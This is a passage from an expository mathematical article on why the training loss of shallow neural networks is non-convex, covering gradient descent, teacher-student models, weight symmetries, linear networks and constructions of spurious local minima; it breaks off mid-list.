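# Non-convex training of shallow neural networks and what can be proved without convexity

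## Networks, loss functions and convexity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training the network means searching for weights that make the function fit some data. The search usually starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in a direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, this procedure provably approaches the lowest possible loss from any starting point. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, because the network passes its inputs through a nonlinear function. Training often works anyway, but sometimes it gets stuck. Much of what mathematicians have proved about why training succeeds or fails concerns shallow networks, which have a single hidden layer.

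### The network and its loss

A shallow network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each of the $n$ terms is one hidden neuron, and $n$ is called the width. Neuron $i$ has a list of $d$ hidden weights, $w_i$. It multiplies each coordinate of the input by the matching weight, adds up the products to get $w_i\cdot x$, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation. The output weight $a_i$ scales the result, and the network sums these scaled results over all neurons. The network has $n(d+1)$ weights, so ten neurons on 100-dimensional inputs have 1,010. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) also uses this form. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, to $w_i\cdot x$ before applying the activation, but most theorems leave it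 out for simplicity.

The most common activation in this theory is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and grows linearly on the other. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The quadratic activation, $z^2$, is rare in practice but makes the whole network a quadratic polynomial in $x$, which can be analyzed with exact algebra. With $\sigma(z)=z$, the network is a linear function of $x$ however many neurons it has.

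In a ReLU network, doubling $w_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the size of an output weight can move into the hidden weights. Some papers go further and fix every output weight at 1, training only the hidden weights, as Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli do in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026). Such a network can never output a negative value.

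To train the network one needs inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with desired outputs, or labels, $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The empirical loss is the average squared error on these examples,

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2,$$

and the population loss replaces the average over examples by the expected value over the whole distribution of inputs, $L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]$. (Some authors drop the factor ½, which only tidies the derivative.) The population loss is what the empirical loss approaches with unlimited data. Nobody can compute it for photographs or text, but for inputs from a Gaussian distribution it often has an explicit formula, and it is free of the accidents of a particular sample. For that reason a large share of the exact results are about the population loss.

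Both losses are functions of the weights, with the data held fixed. One can picture each loss as a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight and its value as the height.

### Convex functions

A function $g$ is convex if, for any two points $u$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$g\big(tu+(1-t)v\big)\le t\,g(u)+(1-t)\,g(v).$$

The left side is the height of the graph somewhere between $u$ and $v$. The right side is the height, at the same place, of the chord joining the points on the graph at $u$ and $v$. The graph of a convex function never rises above its chords. The parabola $u^2$ is convex, but a curve with two separate dips is not, because the chord joining the two bottoms passes below the hump between them.

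A local minimum is a point at least as low as every point in some neighbourhood of it, and a global minimum is at least as low as every point. For a convex function $g$, every local minimum is global. If $g(v)<g(u)$ for some $v$, then by the chord inequality the value of $g$ a fraction $t$ of the way from $u$ to $v$ is at most $t\,g(v)+(1-t)\,g(u)$, which is less than $g(u)$ for every positive $t$. So there are lower points arbitrarily close to $u$, and $u$ is not a local minimum.

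A version with derivatives is more useful for algorithms. The gradient $\nabla g$ is the vector of partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, rearrange the chord inequality and let $t$ shrink to zero, which gives

$$g(u)\ge g(v)+\nabla g(v)\cdot(u-v).$$

The graph of $g$ lies on or above each of its tangent planes. If the gradient at $v$ is zero, the inequality reduces to $g(u)\ge g(v)$ for all $u$, so $v$ is a global minimum.

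### Gradient descent and where it stops

Gradient descent repeats the update

$$u_{s+1}=u_s-\alpha\,\nabla g(u_s),$$

where the step size $\alpha$, also known as the learning rate, sets how far each step goes. On the parabola $u^2$, whose slope is $2u$, a step size of ¼ halves the distance to the minimum every time, and a step size above 1 overshoots by more and more until the iterates diverge. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the point moves continuously according to $du/d\tau=-\nabla g(u)$. On the same parabola it glides from 1 towards 0 as $e^{-2\tau}$. Along the flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it never rises. Theorists like gradient flow because it removes the step size from the problem.

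Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, gives the standard guarantee. Let $g$ be convex, let it have a minimum, and let its gradient change by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then, with a step size $\alpha\le 1/L$, the gap between the current value and the minimum after $s$ steps is at most $\|u_0-u_*\|^2/(2\alpha s)$, where $u_*$ is a global minimum. The starting point affects the constant and nothing else. Take convexity away and keep the other assumptions, and the theorem shrinks to a statement about slopes: any point that the iterates settle on has zero gradient, and if $g$ is bounded below, the smallest squared gradient seen so far decreases at least as fast as a constant over $s$. Neither fact says how high up that point is. (With ReLU even the condition on the gradient needs care, since the empirical loss has creases where the gradient jumps.)

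A point with zero gradient is a critical point, or stationary point. The curve $g(u)=(u^2-1)^2+0.3u$ has three of them. Its left dip, near $u=-1.04$, has height about −0.31 and is the global minimum. Its right dip, near 0.96, has height about 0.29 and is a spurious local minimum, meaning a local minimum whose loss is higher than the global one. Between them, near 0.08, is a local maximum. Gradient flow converges to the spurious minimum from any point to the right of this maximum, and to the global minimum from any point to the left. Gradient descent with modest steps behaves the same way. Weissmann proves a capture theorem: under mild conditions, once the iterates come close enough to an isolated local minimum, spurious or global, they never leave its neighbourhood and they converge to it.

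With two or more weights there is another kind of critical point, the saddle, from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others. The function $u^2-v^2$ has one at the origin, shaped like a mountain pass. Under gradient flow, a point that starts exactly on the line $v=0$ converges to the origin. Any other starting point escapes, but this can take a while if $v$ starts small. Since $v$ grows as $e^{2\tau}$, an initial offset of $10^{-6}$ takes about 6.9 units of time to reach 1, and an offset of $10^{-12}$ takes twice as long.

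This example is a strict saddle, at which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Weissmann reports the known result that gradient descent from a random start, with small constant steps, avoids strict saddles with probability one under suitable regularity assumptions. The result does not cover how long the escape takes, or flatter cases such as $u^2-v^4$, which decreases away from the origin along $v$ but has zero second derivative there in that direction. Spurious local minima are therefore the main worry for a non-convex loss, followed by slow or degenerate saddles.

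### Teacher and student

When a network trained on real data ends with a loss above zero, it is hard to say why. The network may be too small for the task, the labels may contain noise, or the optimiser may have stopped in a bad place. The teacher-student setting removes the first two explanations. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the label for every input, and a second network, the student, starts from random weights and trains to match those labels. A teacher with $k$ neurons, hidden weights $v_j$ and output weights $b_j$ computes $T(x)=b_1\,\sigma(v_1\cdot x)+\dots+b_k\,\sigma(v_k\cdot x)$. For a student $f$ with $n$ neurons the population loss is then

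$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-T(x))^2\big].$$

What can go wrong depends on how $n$ compares with $k$.

A student with $n$ neurons generally cannot match a teacher with $k > n$ neurons, so the question is how best to approximate it. Şimşek and colleagues study this for Gaussian inputs, an S-shaped activation (the error function) and a teacher whose hidden weight vectors are orthonormal (mutually perpendicular and of length one). Each student neuron could copy one teacher neuron or average several. They prove that the best arrangement of this type has $n-1$ student neurons each copying one teacher neuron and the last averaging all the remaining teacher neurons. In their simulations, gradient flow reached this arrangement from every random start when $n$ was below about $0.46k$. When $n$ was above about $0.6k$, each student neuron always ended up approximately copying a different teacher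 neuron. Between these values, some runs ended in each arrangement.

At equal width, $n=k$, the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, so the minimum loss is zero. An overparameterised student, with $n>k$, can also do so, for instance by copying the teacher and setting the remaining output weights to zero. In the teacher-student literature, "overparameterised" describes a student wider than its teacher, but Huang and colleagues warn that practitioners use the word to compare the number of weights with the amount of training data.

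When $n\ge k$, the student can reach zero loss by construction, so if it settles at a positive loss, the cause must be a failure of optimisation. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) train many students from different random starts on the same teacher and count the fraction whose loss drops below $10^{-18}$. That fraction fell as they added neurons to the teacher with two-dimensional inputs, and rose with the input dimension when the teacher had four neurons.

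The same experiments give reason for caution in generalizing theorems from this setting. Many proofs assume an orthonormal teacher, which *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes as a standard assumption, while other studies draw the teacher's weights at random. Sandbrink and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects how hard the teacher is to learn. Teachers whose neurons point in very different directions were the easiest in almost all their simulations, and teachers whose neurons all point into one narrow cone were the hardest. Real tasks are not generated by a small hidden network, so a success in the teacher-student setting carries over only where its assumptions hold. A failure is still informative because it rules out any general guarantee that gradient descent succeeds whenever a perfect solution exists.

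A result about the population loss needs a further argument before it applies to a training set. Sandbrink and colleagues consider one ReLU student neuron with a bias learning from one teacher neuron, with unlimited Gaussian data and the output weight always at its optimal value. The loss landscape has no spurious minima, but some training paths take the neuron's kink far out before it returns. On a finite sample, the kink can pass beyond the last data point, where the neuron either outputs zero on every example or is linear on every example, and it may never come back.

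### The easy weights and the hard ones

The two kinds of weights in a shallow network are not equally difficult. Freeze the hidden weights, and let $z_i$ be the list of outputs that neuron $i$ produces on the $N$ training inputs. The empirical loss becomes

$$\hat L(a)=\frac{1}{2N}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i z_i-y\Big\|^2,$$

which is ordinary least squares in the output weights. Garrigos and Gower give the one-line reason why it is convex: its matrix of second derivatives is a matrix times its own transpose, and such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The population loss is convex in the output weights for the same reason. Finding the best $a$ for given hidden weights is a textbook problem with no traps.

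The random features method leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values and trains only the output weights. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that this method can fail even when the target is a single ReLU neuron. With standard Gaussian inputs, there is a ReLU neuron, with a bias and a weight vector of norm $d^2$, that random features cannot approximate to within an average squared error of 1/50 unless the number of features times the largest output weight grows exponentially in $d$. Gradient-based training of the hidden weights learns single ReLU neurons easily, at least in the versions without a bias that the theory covers.

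Another approach, variable projection, trains the hidden weights and eliminates the output weights by re-solving a least-squares problem for them whenever the hidden weights change. *Train Like a (Var)Pro* (2020) uses it to speed up training, and *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) uses it to reduce the analysis to the hidden weights alone. The reduced loss can still be non-convex. Sandbrink and colleagues compute it for two student and two teacher ReLU neurons without biases. If the teacher's output weights have the same sign, every path leads to the global minimum. If they have opposite signs, there are spurious local minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, leaving the other unmatched. The output weights are already optimal at these minima, so the obstacle is entirely in the directions of the hidden weights.

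## Why a nonlinear activation makes the loss non-convex

A shallow network's output is linear in its output weights, so for fixed hidden weights, least squares finds the best output weights without getting stuck in bad local minima. The hidden weights affect the output only through the nonlinear activation, so the same argument doesn't apply to them. A single neuron and a single training example are enough to show how it fails.

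### One ReLU neuron

Take a ReLU neuron with one weight $w$, an output weight fixed at 1, and the example $x=1$, $y=1$. Its loss is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,w)-1\big)^2.$$

At $w=-1$ the neuron outputs 0 and the loss is $\tfrac12$. At $w=1$ it outputs 1 and the loss is 0. The chord between these two points has height $\tfrac14$ at $w=0$, but $L(0)=\tfrac12$. The graph rises above its chord, so the loss is not convex. Without the activation, the loss would be $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, a convex parabola.

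The loss equals ½ for every negative weight, so the gradient there is zero and gradient descent started from a negative weight never moves, even though $w=1$ gives zero loss. Every negative weight is also a spurious local minimum by the definition used here, because no nearby weight has lower loss.

The graph is constant on the left and part of a parabola on the right, so each half is convex on its own. The whole function is not convex because the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, and this slope drops from 0 to −1 at $w=0$. Rister and Rubin (2016), in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks*, prove that ReLU networks of any depth have a similar piecewise structure. If all layers but one stay fixed, the weight space of the remaining layer divides into finitely many convex regions, and the loss is convex on each.

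A loss with a crease can still be convex. If the label is instead $y=-1$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12(\max(0,w)+1)^2$, which is convex because its slope never decreases, jumping up from 0 to 1 at the crease. The slope jumps down at the crease, breaking convexity, only if the neuron's output there is below the label.

### Curvature and error

For a smooth activation, second derivatives make the role of the error exact. The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, and it gives the curvature in every direction. A smooth function is convex if and only if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any point. For one neuron and one example, let $z=w\cdot x$ and $L(w)=\tfrac12(\sigma(z)-y)^2$. The gradient is $(\sigma(z)-y)\,\sigma'(z)\,x$, and differentiating once more gives

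$$\nabla^2L=\Big[\sigma'(z)^2+\big(\sigma(z)-y\big)\,\sigma''(z)\Big]\,xx^\top.$$

The curvature in a direction $v$ is the bracket times $(v\cdot x)^2$, so it has the same sign as the bracket whenever $v\cdot x \neq 0$. The first term in the bracket is a square, so it cannot be negative. It is the curvature the loss would have if we replaced the activation with its tangent line at $z$. The second term is the error times the activation's second derivative, $\sigma''$. It is zero if the activation is linear or the fit is perfect, and negative if the error and $\sigma''$ have opposite signs.

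For a sigmoid with label $y=1$ the two terms combine neatly. Write $s$ for the neuron's output. Then $\sigma'=s(1-s)$ and $\sigma''=s(1-s)(1-2s)$, and the bracket equals

$$s(1-s)^2(3s-1).$$

This is negative exactly when $s<1/3$, or equivalently when the neuron's output differs from its label by more than 2/3. At $z=-2$, the output is about 0.12, the first term is 0.011 and the second is −0.070, so the loss curves downwards.

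With many examples the Hessian is the average of such matrices, so upward curvature from some examples can outweigh downward curvature from others. At weights that fit every example exactly, all the error terms vanish, and the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction. Downward curvature therefore requires errors, which a network with random weights usually makes on many examples.

The same split holds for a whole network $f$. With derivatives taken with respect to all its weights, the Hessian of the loss on one example is $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f$. So negative curvature can arise wherever $f$ is nonlinear in the weights, whatever causes the nonlinearity.

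### Interchangeable neurons

With two or more neurons, we can show non-convexity without using derivatives. Let the teacher be $T(x)=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$, and let the student have two ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1. The student matches the teacher if $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, and also if these two vectors are swapped, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Both settings have zero loss, so if the loss were convex, their midpoint would have zero loss too.

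At the midpoint both neurons have the weights (½, ½), so the student computes $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$. On the input $(1,-1)$ it outputs 0, whereas the teacher outputs 1. More generally, the student matches the teacher when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and otherwise its output is too low by the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. The population loss at the midpoint is therefore positive for any input distribution that gives opposite signs a positive probability. For standard Gaussian inputs, the loss is about 0.09.

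*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a version with two training examples, in which the output weights and biases also vary. Two ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and −1 fit both examples exactly. Swapping the neurons gives a second perfect fit. Halfway between the two fits, both output weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 everywhere and the average squared error is ½.

A teacher with $k$ neurons has $k!$ copies in the student's weight space, one for each ordering of its neurons, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Brea, Şimşek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, point out that this count assumes no two neurons have identical weights, since swapping identical neurons changes nothing. If the activation satisfies $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, as the hyperbolic tangent does, flipping the signs of a neuron's hidden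 and output weights together leaves the network's output unchanged, which multiplies the number of copies by $2^k$. The notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) traces this symmetry to work from the 1990s.

The copies prove non-convexity only if their midpoint computes a function that fits the training data worse. With a linear activation, the midpoint in the example would compute $x_1+x_2$, as both copies do. With ReLU neurons, the midpoint would also fit perfectly if both coordinates were positive at every training point.

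Suppose that the loss of an $n$-neuron network were convex. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the loss, so the average of all $n!$ reorderings of any weights would have a loss no higher than the original. But in the average all the neurons are identical, so the network is equivalent to one neuron with a larger output weight. The usual reason for using more than one neuron is to get a lower loss than any single neuron can, and whenever some network of $n$ neurons does so, the loss is therefore non-convex.

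The one-weight ReLU loss above is not convex, but it is quasi-convex, meaning that the points below any level form a convex set (here, an interval). The two-neuron loss with Gaussian inputs is not even quasi-convex, because both copies have a loss below 0.05 but their midpoint does not. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, trace the same failure of quasi-convexity to symmetries of the weights in general.

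The copies don't hinder training, since they all have the same loss, but the loss landscape between them contains other critical points. Brea and colleagues move from one copy to another by bringing two neurons together until they coincide, while minimising the loss over all other parameters, then swapping the two neurons and retracing the path. They show that this path must contain a saddle.

### Linear networks

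Non-convexity has a second source besides the activation: the network multiplies hidden weights by output weights. To see its effect alone, remove the activation. One linear neuron with hidden weight $w$ and output weight $a$, trained on $x=1$, $y=1$, has the loss

$$L(a,w)=\tfrac12(aw-1)^2.$$

The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have zero loss, but their midpoint, the origin, has loss ½. So the loss is not convex, even though the network is linear in $x$ and the loss is convex in $a$ and in $w$ separately. At the origin, the first term of the Hessian $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2f$ vanishes. The second does not, because $f=aw$ has a mixed second derivative of 1, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same decomposition of the Hessian for linear networks of any depth.

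Lejay, Lenôtre and Toubra (2026) analyze this loss in full in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*. Its critical points are the origin, which is a strict saddle, and the curve $aw=1$, on which the loss is zero. Under gradient flow $a^2-w^2$ is constant, so each path stays on a hyperbola. Paths that start with $a=-w$ converge to the origin, and all others converge to a global minimum.

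In every shallow linear network with one output, every local minimum of the loss is also global. The network computes $u\cdot x$ with $u=\sum_i a_iw_i$, and its loss is $F(u)$ for a convex function $F$. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to each $w_i$ is zero, so $a_i\nabla F(u)=0$. If any $a_i$ is non-zero, then $\nabla F(u)=0$, and the point is a global minimum because $F$ is convex. If every $a_i$ is zero, then $u=0$, and the point is again a global minimum unless $\nabla F(0)\neq 0$. In that case, shifting $w_1$ by $-\delta\nabla F(0)$ for a small $\delta>0$ leaves the loss unchanged, because $a_1=0$. Raising $a_1$ to a much smaller $\varepsilon>0$ then changes the loss by about $-\varepsilon\delta\|\nabla F(0)\|^2$, because $w_1\cdot\nabla F(0)=0$ at a critical point. The loss falls, so the point was not a local minimum.

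Networks with several outputs are harder to analyze, because a narrow hidden layer limits which linear maps the network can compute. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, settled the case of $m$ inputs, $m$ outputs and one hidden layer of $p\le m$ neurons. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the outputs that an unrestricted least-squares fit would predict. Up to equivalent choices of weights, the loss has a single local minimum, which is global. At this minimum, the network projects the least-squares prediction onto the $p$ leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. If the labels are the inputs, this is principal component analysis. Choosing any other $p$ eigenvectors gives a saddle, so with $m=10$ and $p=3$ there are 119 such saddles, up to equivalence.

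Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that the loss of a linear network of any depth and any widths is non-convex, that all its local minima are global, and that all its other critical points are saddles. With one hidden layer these saddles are strict, meaning that each has a direction of negative curvature, but with two or more some are not. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(u_1u_2u_3-1)^2$ has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where every second derivative is zero. Later work weakened the assumptions. Lu and Kawaguchi dropped the condition on eigenvalues, Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, dropped all conditions on the data but added one on the widths, and Lejay and colleagues kept only a condition on the inputs.

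| Theorem | Network | Loss | Conditions on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | one hidden layer, as many outputs as inputs | squared | invertible input covariance; $\Sigma$ of full rank with distinct eigenvalues |
| Kawaguchi | any depth, no more outputs than inputs | squared | input covariance and input–label correlation of full rank; $\Sigma$ with distinct eigenvalues |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | any depth and widths | squared | inputs span the input space; labels span the output space |
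| Laurent and von Brecht | any depth, no hidden layer narrower than both input and output | any convex differentiable loss | none |
| Lejay and colleagues | any depth and widths | squared | inputs span the input space |

Laurent and von Brecht's result requires the loss to be differentiable. They give a convex loss with corners for which a two-layer linear network has a spurious local minimum.

Multiplying layers makes the loss non-convex without creating spurious local minima, but adding a nonlinear activation can create them even when the target is a straight line. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) classifies all critical points for networks with biases, the activation $z^3$ and a straight-line target. For $f(x)=x$ on the interval from −1 to 1, its theorem implies that a one-neuron network has a spurious local minimum where it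 computes $1.4x^3$, with an integrated squared error of $8/75$, or about 0.107. The same network can get arbitrarily close to zero error by using a nearly straight part of the cubic far from the origin, but its weights then grow without limit. With three or more neurons, the network can match the line exactly, yet spurious local minima remain at every width.

### A convex loss for a nonlinear neuron

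A neuron with a nonlinear activation can still have a convex loss if the loss function is chosen to suit the activation. For example, logistic regression trains a sigmoid neuron to predict a probability, using the standard loss for probabilities, the log loss $-y\ln\sigma(z)-(1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(z))$. This simplifies to $\ln(1+e^z)-yz$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-y$, and its Hessian with respect to the weights is $\sigma'(z)\,xx^\top$. The Hessian has no term containing the error $\sigma(z)-y$, and $\sigma'$ is positive, so the Hessian is positive semidefinite and the loss is convex for any data set.

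Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, extend the construction to any increasing differentiable activation. Their matching loss is

$$L_\sigma(y,\sigma(z))=\int_{\sigma^{-1}(y)}^{z}\big(\sigma(t)-y\big)\,dt.$$

The matching loss has derivative $\sigma(z)-y$ in $z$ and second derivative $\sigma'(z)\ge0$. It is the squared loss for the identity activation and the log loss for the sigmoid.

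The squared loss of a sigmoid neuron is not convex in the neuron's weighted input $z$. A non-constant convex function on a line grows without limit in at least one direction, but the squared error of a bounded output is bounded. Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth (1995) note in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons* that no bounded activation matches the squared loss. The mismatch also slows training. At $z=-10$ with label 1, the neuron is almost completely wrong, but the slope of the squared loss in $z$ is only about −0.000045. The slope of the log loss there is about −1, roughly 22,000 times larger in magnitude.

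Whether the non-convex loss has spurious local minima depends on the labels. If some weight vector fits every example exactly, the squared loss of a logistic neuron never decreases along a straight line away from that vector, because no prediction moves closer to its label. The loss is still non-convex, but it has no spurious local minima. Auer and colleagues prove that if no weight vector fits the examples, the number of spurious minima can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

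The same method works for ReLU neurons. For the opening example, with $x=1$ and $y=1$, it gives $\tfrac12\max(0,w)^2-w$, which is convex and minimised at $w=1$. Its slope is −1 for every negative weight, so gradient descent no longer gets stuck there. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) uses this type of loss in place of the squared loss when an adversary has corrupted some labels. The true weights minimise both losses when the labels are exact, but with noisy labels, minimising the convex loss may not minimise the squared loss.

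Changing the loss does not make training convex in the weights when several neurons do better than one. The argument from averaging reorderings of the neurons does not depend on the squared error, so it also applies to the log loss and any other measure of error on the network's output.

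## Bad local minima and the hardness of training on arbitrary data

The loss of a shallow linear network with one output is non-convex, yet all its local minima are global. With a nonlinear activation and arbitrary data, gradient descent can stop at a spurious local minimum, and finding the best weights can be intractable for every algorithm. Some training problems have spurious local minima but are still easy to solve by other methods.

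### One neuron with exponentially many minima

Auer and colleagues use saturation to prove that a sigmoid neuron can have exponentially many local minima under the squared loss. Take one weight $w$ and one example $(x,y)$. The squared error $(\sigma(wx)-y)^2$ is zero at a single value of $w$ and levels off on both sides, where the neuron's output approaches 0 or 1. A larger input $x$ makes this dip narrower and moves it closer to $w=0$. The loss on several examples is a sum of such curves. If two inputs differ enough in size, each dip lies where the other curve is nearly flat, so the sum has a local minimum near each dip.

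Their two-example illustration uses the inputs 10 and 0.7 with labels 0.55 and 0.25. The total squared error has two local minima, one of about 0.064 near $w=0.01$ and one of about 0.303 near $w=-1.57$. Gradient descent from $w=-2$ ends at the second, where the error is almost five times the lowest error.

With a single weight $w$, $n$ examples can produce $n$ local minima if they are added one at a time, each with a much larger input than the last. Each new example creates a minimum close to $w=0$, where the earlier loss hardly varies, and adds almost a constant to the loss near the earlier minima, so those remain. In $d$ dimensions, if every example has a single non-zero coordinate, the loss splits into $d$ separate functions, one for each weight, and any choice of one minimum per weight is a local minimum of the full loss. Spreading $n$ examples evenly over the coordinates gives $\lfloor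 n/d\rfloor^d$ minima. Ten examples in two dimensions give 25, and 100 examples in 20 dimensions give $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion.

Nearly all of these minima can be spurious. Suppose every label is 0.6 and each coordinate has five positive inputs of very different sizes. At any dip, each larger input saturates the neuron at 1 and adds 0.16 to the loss, while each smaller input leaves the output near 0.5 and adds 0.01. The five dips therefore have losses of about 0.04, 0.19, 0.34, 0.49 and 0.64, and only one of the $5^{20}$ combinations is the global minimum.

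The proof uses inputs of extremely different sizes, though the two-example case shows that moderate sizes can be enough. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data produce exponentially many minima. With a bias term, $\lfloor n/2d\rfloor^d$ minima are still possible. The argument requires a bounded error, so it does not cover the squared error of a ReLU neuron, which is unbounded.

### ReLU networks and the best linear fit

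A different construction works for ReLU networks on almost every data set. In *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) consider a shallow network with one output, at least two hidden neurons, and biases in both layers. The activation has two linear pieces that meet at zero, with a positive slope on the right and a different, non-negative slope on the left. If the training inputs are distinct and no affine function fits the labels exactly, the empirical loss has infinitely many spurious local minima, each with the same loss as the best affine fit.

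A data set with three examples shows both steps of the proof. Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2 and the labels 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is $x/2-1/6$. It predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, so the squared errors add up to 1/6 and the loss, which is half their average, is 1/36.

The first step sets the network's weights and biases so that it computes this line. One ReLU neuron computes $\max(0,\,x/2+5/6)$, which is positive at all three inputs, and the output bias subtracts 1. Every other neuron has zero hidden weight, a hidden bias of 1 and zero output weight. All neurons then receive positive inputs on all the data, and they still do after any small enough change to the weights and biases. Near this point the network therefore computes only straight lines on the training inputs, and no line has a lower loss, so the point is a local minimum. Doubling a neuron's hidden weight and bias and halving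 its output weight gives another local minimum, and repeating this gives infinitely many.

The second step finds a point with lower loss by breaking the line. The errors of a least-squares line add up to zero. In the example the first prediction is too low by 1/6, and the other two are too high by 1/6 in total. Raising the first prediction by a small $t$ and lowering the other two by $t$ should therefore help. Write $\bar y$ for the line's prediction. Two ReLU neurons can do this by computing

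$$\max\big(0,\bar y-\tfrac1{12}-t\big)-\max\big(0,\tfrac1{12}-\bar y-t\big)+\tfrac1{12},$$

where 1/12 is halfway between the first two predictions. The squared errors now add up to $1/6-2t/3+3t^2$, which at $t=1/9$ is 7/54, or about 0.130 instead of 0.167. The linear fit is therefore a spurious minimum. For general data, the proof looks for a split of the sorted predictions at which the errors on the left do not cancel. Some data have no such split, for instance when the best line is flat, and Yun and colleagues handle them with a separate argument.

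The spurious minimum persists even when the activation is nearly linear. With slopes 1 and $1+\varepsilon$, two neurons with output weights $1/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$ can still reproduce $\max(0,x-1)$ on the three inputs, which fits all the labels exactly. So for every positive $\varepsilon$ the global minimum has zero loss, while the loss at the spurious minimum stays at 1/36. At $\varepsilon=0$ the network is linear, and 1/36 becomes the lowest possible loss.

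These minima exist at every width, even in networks with more neurons than examples. They are flat, since small changes to the weights can leave the loss unchanged. They are therefore compatible with the known result that such wide networks have no spurious valleys, which are regions of low loss cut off from every global minimum.

The theorem does not establish how often training ends at one of these points. Its construction requires every neuron to be active on every example. A neuron with zero bias is never active on both an input and its negative, so on data centred at zero, a random start with small biases is usually far from the region where this holds.

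A single sigmoid neuron has no spurious local minima when some weights fit the data perfectly, but a network with two hidden neurons can have them. Yun and colleagues give an example with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) and labels 0, 0 and 1. Because the third input is the midpoint of the other two, a linear function's prediction there must be the average of its other two predictions, and the best linear fit predicts 1/3 for all three inputs. A network with two hidden neurons can fit the labels exactly, but it also has a local minimum where it makes the same predictions as the best linear fit. The proof covers the sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, arctangent, quadratic and ReLU activations.

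He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks*, extend the two-step construction to networks of any depth, with several outputs and any piecewise linear activation that is not linear. The loss can be any continuously differentiable function whose derivative is zero only when the prediction equals the label. They again assume that the inputs are distinct and that no linear model fits the data. They also assume that every hidden layer is wider than the output layer and that, at some kink of the activation, the slopes on either side do not add up to zero. This last condition excludes $|z|$, but it is unnecessary if the hidden layers are slightly wider.

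The activation's kinks divide weight space into cells, and within a cell, whether a neuron is on or off for a given example does not change. For one hidden layer, a two-piece activation and a convex loss, the loss in a cell is a convex function of products of output and hidden weights. Every local minimum in a cell therefore has the lowest loss in that cell, and a path of constant loss connects all of them. In the three-point example, the network can compute only straight lines in the cell where every neuron is active on every input, and the lowest loss there is 1/36.

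### A fully classified landscape

For cubic activations and a straight-line target, Ibragimov and colleagues found a rule that separates spurious minima from saddles. The network computes $f(x)=c+\sum_i v_i(w_ix+b_i)^3$, the target is $x$ on the interval from −1 to 1, and the loss is $\int_{-1}^{1}(f(x)-x)^2\,dx$. The pivot of neuron $i$ is the point $-b_i/w_i$, where the input to its activation is zero.

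A critical point with two different pivots $p$ and $q$ is a global minimum. Write $r(x)=f(x)-x$ for the error. At a critical point the derivatives with respect to the output bias $c$, the output weights and the hidden biases all vanish, so the integral of $r$ times each of the functions $1$, $(x-p)^3$, $(x-q)^3$ and $(x-p)^2$ is zero, provided the neuron with pivot $p$ has a non-zero output weight. Linear combinations of these four functions give every polynomial of degree 3 or less. Since $r$ is such a polynomial, $\int r^2\,dx=0$ and the network computes $x$ exactly.

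At every other critical point, all neurons that depend on $x$ share one pivot, and the network computes a constant or a single shifted cubic. Solving the remaining equations leaves these cases:

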